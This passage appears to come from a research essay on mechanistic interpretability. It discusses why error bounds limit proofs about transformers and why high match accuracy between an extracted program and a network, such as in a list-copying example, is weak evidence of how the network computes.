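The main obstacle was small, unstructured errors. In practice they largely cancel out, but a proof has to allow for all of them adding up, and this worst-case error grows as they pass through the network. The experiments covered only networks with one attention layer and no MLP or normalisation. In GPT-2's layer 11, the 3,040 neurons without a description would all count as unstructured, so the current listing could not support a useful proof.

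A proof of this kind also bounds how often the network gives the right answer. It doesn't establish that the network follows the steps in the pseudocode, although a tight bound that takes little computation to prove is hard to get from a badly wrong description.

### The same outputs from different programs

High agreement between a program and a network is weak evidence about how the network works when both are nearly always right. The 600 permutation-checking transformers that Sun and Toneva built from six programs were all at least 96% accurate. Any program that solves the task correctly would therefore have a match accuracy of at least 96% on all of them, including the 500 that run one of the other five programs. A 90% threshold couldn't distinguish a program that sorts the list from one that looks for duplicates.

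Huang and colleagues are better protected against this than someone who guesses a program, because they derive each line from particular weights in the network. But afterwards they fit constants to replace the pruned inputs and train the leftover tables on the task itself, so a program that has lost an important part of the network's computation could partly recover its score.

In one of their results, match accuracy would favour the wrong program. One network learned to copy lists in which no pair of neighbouring tokens occurs twice. At step 3,300 of training, the extracted program finds the right place by matching the current token and the previous token separately and adding the two scores. By the end of training, the MLP layer combines three neighbouring tokens into a single code, and the program matches those codes instead. The network copies almost perfectly at both stages.

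The program extracted from the final network's weights has a match accuracy of 91%. The earlier program solves the task 99% of the time, and the final network is right on at least 99.7% of inputs at every length, so we calculate that these two would agree on about 98% of inputs. The earlier program would therefore match the final network more often than the network's own program does. To find out which program the final network runs, we would have to intervene on its intermediate values, for example by removing the combined code and leaving the separate tokens in place.
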